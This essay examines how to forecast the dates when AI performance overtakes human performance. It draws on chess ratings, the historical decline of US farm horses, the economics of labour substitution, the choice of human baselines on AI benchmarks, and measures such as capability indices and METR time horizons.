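# When AI overtakes people: forecasting capability crossovers and testing for a single turning point

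## What a crossover is, and why it might matter more than a new model

In AI forecasting, a crossover is the date when one measured curve overtakes another. The usual example is the date when AI systems begin to do a task better than people. Forecasters want these dates to inform practical decisions. An employer needs more than an AI system's test score to decide whether to hire, and a ministry needs more than news of a new system to predict when work will change. Both need to know how the system compares with the people who do the job now and how quickly the gap is closing.

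*Capability* is what an AI system can do when given a task under specified conditions, measured for example by the share of a set of programming problems it solves or by its chess rating. A *human baseline* is the measured performance of a specified group of people on the same tasks, with specified time, tools and pay. The group must be specified because people differ widely, and a program that beats beginners may lose to every professional. *Adoption* is the share of people or firms that use AI, or the share of tasks for which it is used. A *turning point* is a date after which events depart lastingly from the earlier trend.

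A crossover is the point at which AI performance overtakes human performance, and anyone with data for both can find it. Showing that a crossover was also a turning point requires separate evidence about what changed afterwards. For example, a chess program can overtake the world champion on a known date without changing wages, employment or almost anything else.

People who argue that crossovers matter make two different claims. One is that programs passed a given group of people on a given task in a given year. The other compares what AI can do with how much people use it. Suppose that in 2024 software could draft a law firm's contracts as well as the firm's lawyers, but the lawyers didn't use it until 2027. A forecaster who relied only on the 2024 date to predict when the firm would start using the software would have been three years early.

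Both claims differ from the most common way of dating change, by the release of a new model (a newly trained AI system). Release dates are public and exact, which partly explains their popularity. But a release moves only one of the curves, and how much that matters depends on where the other one is.

### Andy Jones's three examples

The best-known statement of the case comes from Andy Jones, in *Horses*, a five-minute talk given at a small workshop in the summer of 2025 and published that December. Jones was an early research hire at Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. His first example is the engine, which he says improved steadily but became equivalent to horses suddenly. Steam engines date from about 1700 and, on his figures, engines then improved by 20% a decade for two centuries. For the first 120 years this had no effect on horses. Then, between 1930 and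 1950, 90% of the horses in the United States disappeared.

His second example is chess. Chess programs gained about 50 rating points a year for forty years, starting in 1985. A human grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000, but to lose 90% ten years later.

Jones's third example is his own job. In 2024 he and other long-serving staff answered about 4,000 questions a month from new hires. In December Claude became good enough to answer some of them. Six months later, 80% of the questions that used to reach Jones no longer did, and Claude was answering 30,000 a month at what he estimates is a thousandth of his cost. He observes that he had six months, compared with decades for horses and years for chess masters.

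The three cases are less alike than the talk suggests. Only the chess case measures performance directly. The number of horses on farms and the number of questions staff take to a colleague both measure adoption, and Jones gives no figure for whether Claude's answers were as good as his. The third case also uses a different kind of steady curve, the world's capital spending on AI data centres, which he puts at the equivalent of 2% of US GDP a year. He thinks this spending has kept doubling over the past few years and will probably continue to do so for the next few. But spending is an input, and a human employee can't be scored on the same scale, so nobody could have used it to predict what happened in December.

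If 80% of 4,000 questions moved from colleagues to Claude, they account for 3,200 of the 30,000 it answered. Unless hiring had grown a great deal, nearly nine in ten of the questions Claude answered were ones nobody had been asking a colleague. Some of what looks like replacement was new demand, because asking Claude took very little effort.

### Why steady gains show up late

The mechanism behind the chess example is a piece of arithmetic. Chess organisations rate players on the Elo scale, which they calculate from wins and losses against other rated players. As a guide to the numbers, Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, gives about 1000 for a beginner, 1800 for a strong club player and 2795 for Garry Kasparov when he lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. If one player leads another by *d* points, the leader's expected score is

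E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as one, a draw as half and a loss as nothing. With equal ratings *d* is zero and E is one half. The curve is S-shaped. It is nearly flat when the players are far apart and steepest when they are level. The table applies the formula to a person whose rating stays put while a program gains 50 points a year.

| Time | Person's lead in points | Person's expected score |
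|---|---|---|
| 20 years before equality | 1,000 | 99.7% |
| 10 years before | 500 | 94.7% |
| 5 years before | 250 | 80.8% |
| Equality | 0 | 50.0% |
| 5 years after | −250 | 19.2% |
| 10 years after | −500 | 5.3% |
| 20 years after | −1,000 | 0.3% |

In the first ten years of the table, the person's score falls by five percentage points, which a player could attribute to a bad season. In the ten years around the point where the person and the program are equal, it falls by more than sixty, even though the program improves by exactly the same amount in both decades.

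This is also the best argument against using release dates to mark when change happens. If a new program is 200 points stronger than the last, and the human champion led the old one by 800 points, the champion's expected score drops from 99% to 97% and hardly anyone notices. If the champion led by only 100 points, the same improvement drops the expected score from 64% to 36%, and the program now usually wins.

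Jones's figures do not quite fit the formula. An expected score of 90% requires 10^(−d/400) to equal one ninth, so *d* is 400 × log₁₀ 9, or about 382 points. Going from 90% to 10% therefore requires a swing of about 763 points, which would take a little over 15 years at 50 points a year, not the ten Jones gives. Ten years at that rate give 500 points, which is still enough to go from 81% to 19%.

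The rate itself holds up reasonably well. *Progress over the last 18 years*, a post by Banks on a chess-programming forum, compares the winner of a 2006 amateur championship for programs with the leading engine 18 years later and finds a gain of about 950 points, or 53 a year. The comparison slightly overstates progress, since an amateur champion may not have been the best program of its day. *Historic trends in chess AI*, by AI Impacts, a research group that collects histories of technical progress, covers 1984 to 2018 using ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against each other on standard hardware. It found one jump, in 2008, worth four years of ordinary progress, and none worth more than ten. With that jump added to a decade of ordinary progress, the 2000s had roughly fourteen years' worth, or 700 points, which is close to what Jones needs. In that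 case, part of the suddenness came from a real jump in the programs, and progress was a little less smooth than the smooth-curve account suggests.

His starting date is harder to reconcile with the record. He has grandmasters winning 90% of their games in 2000, three years after Deep Blue beat the world champion under standard tournament time controls. Hardware probably explains the discrepancy, since Deep Blue was a supercomputer. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* reports that on ordinary machines the best program stood at 1631 points in 1984, and that only by 2005 did a program, Shredder 9, pass human level on a desktop processor. If equality is placed in 2005, the formula gives the top human players 81% in 2000 and 19% in 2010. The same crossover can therefore be dated to 1997 or 2005, depending on how much computing power the forecaster allows.

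The length of a crossover also depends on which humans AI is compared with. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that programs took about 49 years to go from beginner level (about 800 points) to superhuman level (above the human record of 2882). Measured against a single grandmaster, the crossover lasts ten or fifteen years. The chess figures are not a guide to other tasks. AI Impacts (2020) found that programs for sorting photographs into categories went from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one in three years.

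### How fast the horses went

The rating formula doesn't directly apply to horses, because farmers chose between tractors and draft animals by comparing costs, not by scoring head-to-head contests. Identical farms would all have switched in the same season, but farms differ in size, crops and wages, so the switch spread over years. We need historical records to determine how many.

Those records do not support Jones's dates. The figures below come from *Horses and Mules*, a US Department of Agriculture table of farm census data from 1840 to 1959.

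| Census | Horses and mules on US farms | Change since previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 24.1 million | |
| 1920 | 25.2 million | +5% |
| 1930 | 18.9 million | −25% |
| 1940 | 13.9 million | −26% |
| 1950 | 7.6 million | −45% |
| 1959 | 3.0 million | −61% |

The number of horses and mules on US farms fell by 60% between 1930 and 1950, compared with the 90% given in the talk. Horses alone also fell by 60%, from 13.5 million to 5.4 million, according to USDA's *Specified Livestock on Farms by Age and Sex Groups*. The combined number did fall by nearly 90% over a longer period, dropping 88% from 1920 to 1959. Jones closes by hoping that people get "the two decades that horses did", but horses had about four.

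The decline is longer if we count city horses, whose numbers fell earlier than those of farm horses. Time magazine gave national totals of 23.0 million horses in 1910 and 21.5 million in 1920. The farm count was about 19.8 million in both years, so the number off farms must have dropped from roughly 3.2 million to 1.7 million while the number on farms was still at its peak.

The census does support another part of the argument, that the trend before 1920 showed no sign of the coming decline. The number of horses and mules on farms had risen almost sixfold since 1840, throughout the age of steam, so anyone extrapolating from it in 1915 would have forecast more horses.

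Measuring the work horses did, instead of counting the animals, makes a better case for suddenness than the one Jones makes. Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, a report for the Department of Agriculture, lists how many horse-drawn and tractor-drawn machines American farms had in 1941 and 1956 and how many acres each covered. Multiplying the two for 1941 puts horses on about 79% of the acreage planted with corn and cotton planters. By 1956 their share was about 12%. Their share of mowing fell from about 74% to 5%. For grain drills, which sow wheat and similar crops, it was already down to about 40% in 1941 and was 2% in 1956. (The 1941 shares assume that every farm with a tractor used it for everything, so if anything they are too low for horses.) The fall in planting, from four fifths to one eighth in fifteen years, is close to the chess grandmaster's.

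Many farms kept horses and mules after they had little work for them. Csorba reports that in 1956 about 15% of the horses and mules on farms did no farm work or only carried riders, and that two thirds of the farms that still worked them did so on fewer than ten days in the year. The date a forecaster gave for the crossover would therefore have depended on the measure. The number of horses fell gradually, their use in planting fell much more abruptly, and the number of tractors would have given a third date. American farms had about 246,000 tractors in 1920 and 4.69 million in 1954, the first census in which tractors outnumbered horses and mules, according to Southeast AgNet (2026), a farm news service.

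### What held the tractor back

Economists long puzzled over why farmers took forty years to adopt the tractor if it was so much better. The real price of a mid-size tractor was about as low in the 1920s as in the 1940s and 1950s, yet farmers bought far fewer in the 1920s. The usual explanations were obstacles such as scarce credit or farms too small to justify a whole machine.

Manuelli and Seshadri (2014), in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, argue that no such obstacles are necessary. They built a model in which farmers can rent any input by the year and choose the cheapest mix of tractors, horses, labour and land. Given the actual prices, wages and interest rates from 1910 to 1960, the model closely reproduces the S-shaped spread of the tractor.

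Rising tractor quality and changing farm wages drive the result. Manuelli and Seshadri estimated a quality index from the characteristics and prices of nearly every tractor model on sale, and it more than doubled between 1920 and 1955. Wages mattered because working with horses takes a lot of labour. Farm wages were flat until about 1930, halved by 1934, and then doubled between 1940 and 1950. Low wages kept horses competitive through the Depression, and the later rise made them uncompetitive. When Manuelli and Seshadri hold wages at their 1910 level, their model has about 30% too few tractors by the late 1950s. When they hold quality at its 1910 level, the shortfall is severe, especially after 1940. Holding the price of horses fixed makes almost no difference, because the animal itself was a small part of the cost of using it.

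The fit is less impressive than it first looks, because they chose several of the model's parameters to match the number of tractors and horses at both ends of the period, and adjusted farm productivity each year to make output match. After 1940, the number of horses also falls much faster in the model than it did in reality. The counterfactuals are still informative about direction, and they are awkward for Jones's account, in which one line climbs steadily until it meets another that stays still. On farms, both lines moved, because a horse pulled as much in 1945 as in 1915 but the person working it cost much more. A forecaster with a perfect chart of engine efficiency would have got the crossover date wrong without also forecasting wages.

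Gross adds, in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, that early tractors suited only a few farm operations and spread quickly in those. Farmers adopted tractors for the rest of their work only after manufacturers had made a more general machine. This fits the gap between grain drills and planters in 1941. It also means that the slow national curve was partly an average of faster curves that started at different times.

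### Whether people are in the horse's position

The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers with horses in the early 1980s, long before Jones's talk, and expected human labour to lose its importance in the same way. Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015), think he overlooked several differences. People want some things specifically from other people, such as teaching, hospitality and sport. They can also own capital, vote and revolt. These differences affect whether a crossover in performance becomes a lasting loss for the people overtaken, but not when the crossover happens.

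The economists' main objection is that technology keeps creating new and more complex tasks at which people, unlike horses, are relatively better than machines. In *The race between machines and humans*, Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that this is why Leontief was wrong when he warned in 1952 that new industries could not employ everyone who wanted a job.

This is less true of horses than it sounds. *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, an online essay by an economist, finds that horses changed tasks repeatedly in the nineteenth century. The railway cut the daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from twenty-nine in early 1830 to one in 1833. But horses were needed to carry railway passengers and freight to and from stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Horses kept getting new tasks until a machine could do nearly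 all of them.

According to the principle of comparative advantage, even a worker who is worse at everything should still have something useful to do. The same essay uses an example to show the limits of this principle. A horse can plough 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles, and a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The horse is relatively better at ploughing, and each acre it ploughs frees the tractor to haul 10 more ton-miles. If those 10 ton-miles earn less than the horse costs to keep, the farmer does better without the horse. Comparative advantage determines which job the horse should do, but it does not guarantee that the job covers the cost of keeping the horse. A short piece from the World Economic Forum (2015) makes the same point, that horses were no longer worth their feed and care at the margin in the years after "peak horse" in the 1910s.

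Readers of the essay pressed a fair objection, which is that tractors also made feed cheaper. Hay lost half its price between 1910 and 1930. Might AI not lower the cost of living as fast as it lowers wages? In the discussion *Learning (more) from horse employment history* gains a small model in reply. Total output is

A_h L^α K_h^(1−α) + A_r K_r

The first term is people (L) working with equipment (K_h), and the second is machines (K_r) working alone. A_h and A_r are the productivity of each arrangement. Owners put their capital wherever it earns more, so a rise in A_r draws equipment away from people. The real wage is proportional to A_h × (A_h/A_r)^((1−α)/α), so it holds steady only if A_h grows at 1−α times the rate of A_r. The conventional value of 1−α is one third, so if machines improve by 10% a year, the technology that assists people has to improve by more than 3% a year to keep wages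 from falling. If it keeps improving by only 1 or 2%, wages eventually fall below subsistence. The model replaces an argument about analogies with a question about two growth rates, though its author calls it a toy and it leaves out everything people want only from other people.

Acemoglu and Restrepo, who raised the objection about tasks, reach a similar condition in *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018). In their full model, automation makes labour cheaper, which discourages further automation and encourages new tasks for people, and the economy can settle into a balance. If capital is cheap enough relative to wages in the long run, there is no balance and machines take over every task. Their disagreement with Leontief is therefore partly about how cheap the machines will get, and history from before those machines existed cannot settle it.

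The remaining differences between people and horses, ownership and politics, are real. People hold all private wealth, and voters can redistribute it. But most people own very little, an objection Brynjolfsson and McAfee raise against their own argument. They cite Thomas Piketty's estimate that the poorer half of any known society owns about 5% of its wealth, and a Credit Suisse estimate that the richest 1% held 48% of the world's wealth in 2014. Someone who lives on wages and owns almost nothing is closer to the horse's position than average wealth suggests, at least until a government steps in. Their model for government action is the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil revenue and pays a yearly dividend to nearly every resident. The 2014 dividend was $1,884, a good deal less than a year's wages.

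## Choosing the human performance to compare against

A forecaster who wants to date a crossover usually has several human scores to choose from. On GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions with four possible answers each, people who had or were working towards PhDs in the relevant subject scored 81%. A second group of PhD-level experts, recruited by OpenAI, scored 70%. A model that scores 75% has therefore overtaken one group of experts but not the other. Skilled people with PhDs in other subjects scored 22%, slightly worse than guessing, so a program that picked answers at random would have overtaken them.

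These scores come from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI capabilities to human expertise*, a March 2026 study that collects published human results. The 22% is odd because GPQA's creators chose the Diamond questions partly for having been answered wrongly by non-specialists. The lab's follow-up, *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), reports that chemists scored 72% on the chemistry questions in the larger main set and outsiders scored 31%. On the Diamond chemistry questions, the figures were 83% and 22%. Selecting questions this way widened the gap from 41 points to 61 without any change in how much chemistry either group knew.

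### Which people

The choice of people usually affects the human baseline more than any other choice. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering school, university and professional subjects, crowd workers (people who do short online tasks for pay) scored 34.5%. The exam's makers estimated a much higher baseline of 89.8% from the 95th percentile of student results. Both numbers have served as "human performance". School pupils can also be the baseline. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* finds that language models overtook good 13-to-14-year-old students (roughly the top fifth) in 2023–2024, wherever it could make the comparison.

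Team scores need particular care because they often combine the results of people who never worked together. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, the average crowd worker scored 77% and a human panel 98%. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, the figures were 60% and nearly 100%. The first panel got credit for a puzzle if at least two of its members had solved it, so its score shows whether people can solve each puzzle at all, but is a poor guide to how well any one member would do on the whole set. The 35% human score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, similarly counts every problem solved by at least one team, with the teams drawn from about 40 strong undergraduates and specialists.

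The right human baseline depends on the decision. A firm considering AI for translation needs to know how well the translators it could hire at the going wage perform, not how well the world's best translator does. Someone asking whether AI can solve problems that no available expert can solve needs the experts' pooled score.

### Time, tools, pay and people who give up

*RE-Bench* (Wijk et al., 2024) is the clearest demonstration that time matters. It comes from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. Sixty-one human experts made 71 eight-hour attempts at seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering, such as making a piece of code run faster. METR gave the same problems to AI agents, which are models that can run programs and work through a task step by step without help.

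| Total time allowed | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | Best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | Experts narrowly ahead |
| 32 hours | Experts scored twice as high as the best agent |

The agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as people, but they gained less from extra hours. So in late 2024, a forecaster could have correctly said either that AI had overtaken experts at this work or that it hadn't, depending on the time budget they chose. METR got the 32-hour results by pooling separate attempts and keeping the best one, which differs from letting one engineer work for four days.

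Those agents are now two years old. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* uses newer evidence from other benchmarks of long tasks. It puts the best models level with skilled non-specialists in late August 2026 and forecasts that they will pass committees of experts by mid-2027. However, its estimates of human performance on such tasks rest on a handful of measurements. It also does not vary the hours allowed, so it cannot date the crossover separately for a two-hour job and a week-long one.

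Tools and familiarity also affect the human baseline. The FrontierMath teams had internet access and four and a half hours. On OSWorld, which tests the ability to carry out tasks on a computer, the human score of 72% comes from computer science students who didn't know the software. An office worker who used it daily would presumably do better, which would make the crossover later. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) notes that a program for that computer game compares less well with people if it may not give commands faster than a human can.

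Pay affects how hard people try. Crowd workers paid a flat fee per question have a reason to hurry, but a bonus for correct answers encourages them to check their work. With neither, people's scores depend partly on their patience. When AI Impacts asked five people to label photographs with no time limit, they kept going until they were tired of improving their guesses.

The human baseline also depends on whether it includes people who fail or quit. In RE-Bench, 18% of the expert attempts scored zero. Had METR dropped them, the experts' average would have been 22% higher (1 divided by 0.82). Excluding people who quit can inflate the human result even more. Suppose twenty people start a long task, eight give up, and nine of the other twelve succeed. The success rate is 75% among those who finished and 45% among those who started. If every AI run counts, including failures, the fair comparison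 is with 45%, unless the eight quit for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty.

### How well researchers report their baselines

In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025), Wei and colleagues drew up a checklist for designing, running and reporting human baselines and used it to review 115 of them. They concluded that existing baselines are not rigorous or well documented enough to support firm claims about whether AI or people perform better.

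Some human baselines in the tables of the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's two studies come from very few test-takers, or none. The perfect human score on VPCT, a test of visual reasoning about physical objects, comes from three volunteers, and the human score on SimpleBench, a set of common-sense questions, comes from nine. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, the 40% baseline is the score of one computer science PhD student who did not especially like mathematics, and the 90% baseline is that of one student who had won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Nobody sat the exam to produce the 89.8% baseline on MMLU. A crossover with a single student is weak evidence about people in general, even if that student's score is accurate.

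Developers could easily report human baselines better. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' knowledge of chemistry and biology, requires them to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they had. If developers summarise the human results differently from the model's, for example by giving the best person's score and the model's average, they must justify it. If they have no human baseline, they must explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible.

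### How long AI takes to cross the human range

If people differ so much, the time AI takes to pass them matters. AI Impacts has measured this time for chess, photographs and four other tasks, and the table compares all six.

| Task | Range crossed | Dates | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to above the human record | 1957–2006 | 49 |
| Draughts | Respectable amateur to world class | 1952–1994 | About 40 |
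| Go | Beginner to the world's top player | Before 1987–2017 | Over 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | 1998–2018 | About 20 |
| Detecting diabetic eye disease | Just below specialists to level with them | 1996–2016 | 20 |
| Sorting photographs | Untrained to trained person | 2012–2015 | 3 |

The evidence for the early dates is weak. The 1957 chess rating comes from a graph whose sources AI Impacts could not find. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses for the 1980s because Go programs did not play in tournaments and had no ratings. The starting date for StarCraft comes from private conversations with people who write programs for the game.

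The date when AI overtakes people depends on which human performance it is compared against. In Go, AI took thirty years to go from beginner to champion level. But Alexander notes in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* that no program had beaten a professional in a fair game as of September 2015, and six months later one beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, by four games to one. Both figures accurately describe how AI overtook people at Go, but a professional player would have cared about the six months.

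The three-year figure for photographs is the least reliable in the table. In this test, a program gets five guesses at what a picture shows. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) uses the median score of five people, 81% correct, as its untrained standard. The program that won the 2012 contest scored 84.7%, above the median but below the best of the five, who scored 89%. The trained standard is the score of a single annotator, 94.9%, which a program passed in 2015 with 95.5%.

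*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* describes a stricter test. Over a year, trained people relabeled 40,000 images, allowing several correct labels per image. The researchers then measured five trained people on the task, and only models from 2020 matched the best of the five. On the 590 categories that are objects, people were still ahead by 4% on the original images. They were ahead by 10% on a newer set, where every model did worse and people did just as well as before. By this standard, the crossover that AI Impacts dates to 2015 happened in 2020, and for objects it had not yet happened.

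Medical diagnosis raises a different difficulty because performance is measured by two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of diseased eyes that a doctor or program catches, and specificity is the share of healthy eyes it clears. Johnson, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, puts the average specialist at 82% sensitivity and 95% specificity. A 1996 program scored 88% and 84%, so it was already better than specialists at catching disease but worse at clearing healthy eyes. Google's 2016 program scored 97.5% and 93.4%. Johnson counts that as level with the specialists and says the climb took about ten years, though the dates given are twenty years apart. A clinic that cared mostly about missed cases could have put the crossover in 1996.

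### Whether the human range is narrow or wide

The table bears on an old argument about what happens once AI matches an ordinary person. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, argues in *My Childhood Role Model* that the distance between a "village idiot" and Einstein is tiny compared with the distance from either to a chimpanzee, because both humans have the same brain parts, arranged the same way, with at most small genetic differences. If AI development moves along that scale, it might take decades to reach the level of a chimpanzee and almost no time to go from the average person to Einstein. In Alexander's illustration, AI passes the two on consecutive days.

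AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* disagrees, citing evidence that people's performance differs enormously even though their brains are alike. A 1957 study found that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition, a third of entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. The proposed explanation is that harmful mutations can make a brain work much worse without changing its design, as breaking a random part can do to a machine. Runners also have nearly identical bodies, yet the best run a mile four times as fast as mediocre ones. A companion essay, *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, rejects outright the argument that AI will cross the human range quickly because human brains are similar.

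AI Impacts admits that most of its examples are board games. It also admits that if human performance would vary widely regardless of the nature of intelligence, that variation is weak evidence about how hard it is to improve an AI.

Alexander, who had found Yudkowsky's argument convincing, tries to reconcile it with the record. He first suggests that brains may be so specialised for other things that playing chess on one is like building a calculator out of blocks inside a video game, and that people differ in how much of their real capacity they can apply to it. But driving uses abilities that brains are built for, and self-driving cars still seemed stuck between the worst and best human drivers when he wrote. He also suggests that machines may be far above people at some parts of a task and far below at others, though it would then be odd for the average to land in the human range so often.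 (A reader gave a good answer to this, that nobody holds contests between people and computers at tasks where one side has no chance.) Alexander thinks the best explanation is that people are so far beyond other animals that the differences among people are large in absolute terms. AI improving at a steady rate would then take a long time to cross the human range, but intelligence might also be easy to scale up, since evolution did it quickly.

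For forecasting, I think AI Impacts has a slightly stronger argument than Yudkowsky. He is describing the distance between brain designs, but a crossover date depends on performance and how fast it improves. The measured times vary too much to use as a default for a new task. A forecaster would do better to measure how two groups of people perform on the task itself, then see how long recent models took to get from one group's level to the other's.

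### Putting people on the same scale as AI models

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to do roughly that for many tasks at once. It started with a capabilities index, which gives each model one score estimated from its results on many benchmarks. The best-known index comes from Epoch AI, a research institute, which fixed the arbitrary scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index*, the index had no human baseline at launch, so readers could compare models with each other but not with people.

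An invented example shows what human lines would add. Suppose the index stands at 150 on 1 January 2026 and rises by 15 points a year, and that ordinary workers would score 150, professionals 165 and the best people 180. The date of each crossover is

date = start + (human score − current AI score) / yearly gain

which gives January 2026, January 2027 and January 2028. One steady line passes "human level" three times, a year apart each time. The formula also gives the cost of a badly measured baseline. If the professionals' score is wrong by 5 points, the date is wrong by four months, and if it is wrong by 15 points, the forecaster has confused them with one of the other groups.

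In its March study, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab used the method behind Epoch's index, but on a different numerical scale. It entered groups of people into the data as if they were models, and sorted published human scores into tiers by the test-takers' qualifications.

| Group | Estimated score | When the best models pass it |
|---|---|---|
| Average Human | 0.55 | Late 2022 |
| Skilled Generalist | 1.54 | Early 2024 |
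| Domain Expert | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Committee of Domain Experts | 2.97 | Nearly reached in March 2026 |
| Top Performer | 4.53 | October 2027 (forecast) |

By these dates, general-purpose models take about three years to go from the level of an average person to that of an expert, which is closer to the time it took with photographs than with chess. The final date is a linear extrapolation from the best models, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028.

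That interval looks too narrow. The Top Performer line is based on only two scores, those of the top player of a game about recognising places and the Olympiad medallist. The medallist scored 90% on MATH problems of every level, but the lab used this as his score on the hardest level alone, where he would probably have done worse. The frontier gains about 0.8 units a year between the first and last rows of the table, so an error of half a unit in the human line would move the date by seven or eight months, which is most of the interval's width. By the August follow-up, the lab had reclassified the medallist as a Domain Expert.

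The lab acknowledges the larger problem that people and models find different things hard. It left out 8 of its 38 benchmarks for that reason, mostly tests of common sense. When it put them back, Average Humans ranked above Domain Experts. Researchers mostly test ordinary people on questions that are easy for people and hard for AI, and experts on questions that are hard for everyone. Ordinary people's results therefore reflect that they beat models at common sense, but not that they would fail at chemistry. Most human groups also had only two to four scores each, from studies with different time limits, tools and incentives.

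A reader of the study objected that average people and experts are still employable, so AI cannot have passed them in any ordinary sense. The lab similarly says that its benchmarks leave out the ambiguity, social context and long iterative work of real jobs. Comparing AI with people on paid work tests more directly whether AI has passed them.

The August study replaces the single scale with four skills and uses nine human tiers. It drops one skill, measured by older question-answering tests, from the forecasts because nobody had run those tests on recent models.

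| Skill | Best models, late August 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Above all nine tiers | Already passed |
| Long tasks | Reaching Skilled Generalists | Past committees of experts by mid-2027 |
| Abstract puzzles | Above Average Humans, below experts | Domain Experts in spring 2027, Top Performers by mid-2028 |

Only 6% of the possible pairs of test and test-taker had a score. To get a stable answer, the researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists on every skill, and that new versions of a model tend to improve on old ones. Even then, four of the ten runs reached a different answer that fits the scores equally well. In those runs, the best models are still below the average person at abstract puzzles and will soon be above everyone at long tasks. The table is based on the other six runs, whose 95% intervals still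 extend several years further, to as late as 2035.

The lab's two studies also give different dates for science. In the March study, models passed Domain Experts in 2025, but in the August study, every model on the science scale since 2023 scored above every human tier. On one chemistry test in the August data, in-domain PhDs scored 43% and the best model scored 81%. The researchers attribute this to such tests rewarding recall across a whole field, while a chemist knows one part of it well. So the 2023 date marks when models overtook people in how much chemistry they can remember. An employer deciding whether to hire a chemist would need a baseline of chemists doing the job.

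## Choosing the AI measure and the shape of its curve

After choosing a human baseline, a forecaster needs a measure of AI performance to compare with it. The three common choices are the score on a single benchmark, a capabilities index, and a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. For the same models, these measures can give very different impressions of how fast AI is improving.

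### Benchmark scores

A benchmark score is usually the percentage of questions a model gets right. It is the easiest measure to compare with people because they can take the same test. But it only distinguishes between models within a limited range of ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that OpenAI's first two GPT models would both score zero on FrontierMath, although the second was much more capable. Similarly, two strong models would both get nearly everything right on an easy test. The useful range is often narrower than 0 to 100%, since guessing gives about 25% on four-option questions and faulty questions can keep a perfect model below 100%.

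The score also depends on the software around the model, often called a harness or scaffold, which passes it information and carries out its actions. Suppose a model scores 60% with a standard harness used for every company's models, and 90% with a custom harness designed for that model. A chart that used the standard harness for an older model and the custom one for this model would show progress that came partly from the harness.

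The 60% is the better figure for a trend line, but a customer who can use the special harness will care more about the 90%. With either figure, the forecaster has to keep the harness fixed or count improvements to it as part of AI progress.

### A capabilities index

Benchmarks wear out within a few years, so Epoch's index joins many of them together. The method resembles item-response theory, which exam designers use to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of students at the same time. Ho and colleagues apply it to whole benchmarks with the formula

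score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α controls how sharply scores rise as models improve. This is the chess rating formula again, with a benchmark in place of the opponent. If α is 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, a model one unit above it scores 73%, and a model two units above it scores 88%.

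The formula lets us compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose model A scores 73% on an easy benchmark and model B scores 50% on a hard one. A third model scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one. This puts it two units above the easy benchmark and one unit below the hard one, so the benchmarks are three units apart. A is one unit above the easy benchmark. B is level with the hard one, and so three units above the easy one, which puts B two units ahead of A.

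Ho and colleagues placed 179 models on a single capability scale using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. The data determine only relative positions, so they had to choose a zero and a unit. On their scale GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and the best models gain about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Epoch's public index rescales the same kind of result. Its zero is also arbitrary, so a model that scores 150 is not 15% more capable than one that scores 130, just as 15°C is not 15% hotter than 13°C.

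The index is least reliable at the top, where forecasters most want to use it. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so the method probably overestimates how hard those benchmarks are. A single number also doesn't show which tasks a model is better at. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, so an employer who needs programming done shouldn't use the same line as one who needs photographs sorted.

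### A time horizon

METR's measure has more familiar units. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and ran AI models on the same tasks. They then estimated the length of task at which each model succeeds half the time. The formula is

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person takes, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β controls how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Rearranged, the odds of success are (h/t)^β. If h is 60 minutes and β is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore a quarter of its 50% horizon. With a smaller β the gap between the two is wider.

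A model with a one-hour horizon may finish a task that takes people an hour in two minutes, yet fail at many five-minute jobs that the test left out. The horizon also depends on which people METR timed. A programmer who already knows the code may need a tenth of the time a skilled stranger needs, so timing that programmer instead would turn a ten-hour task into a one-hour task.

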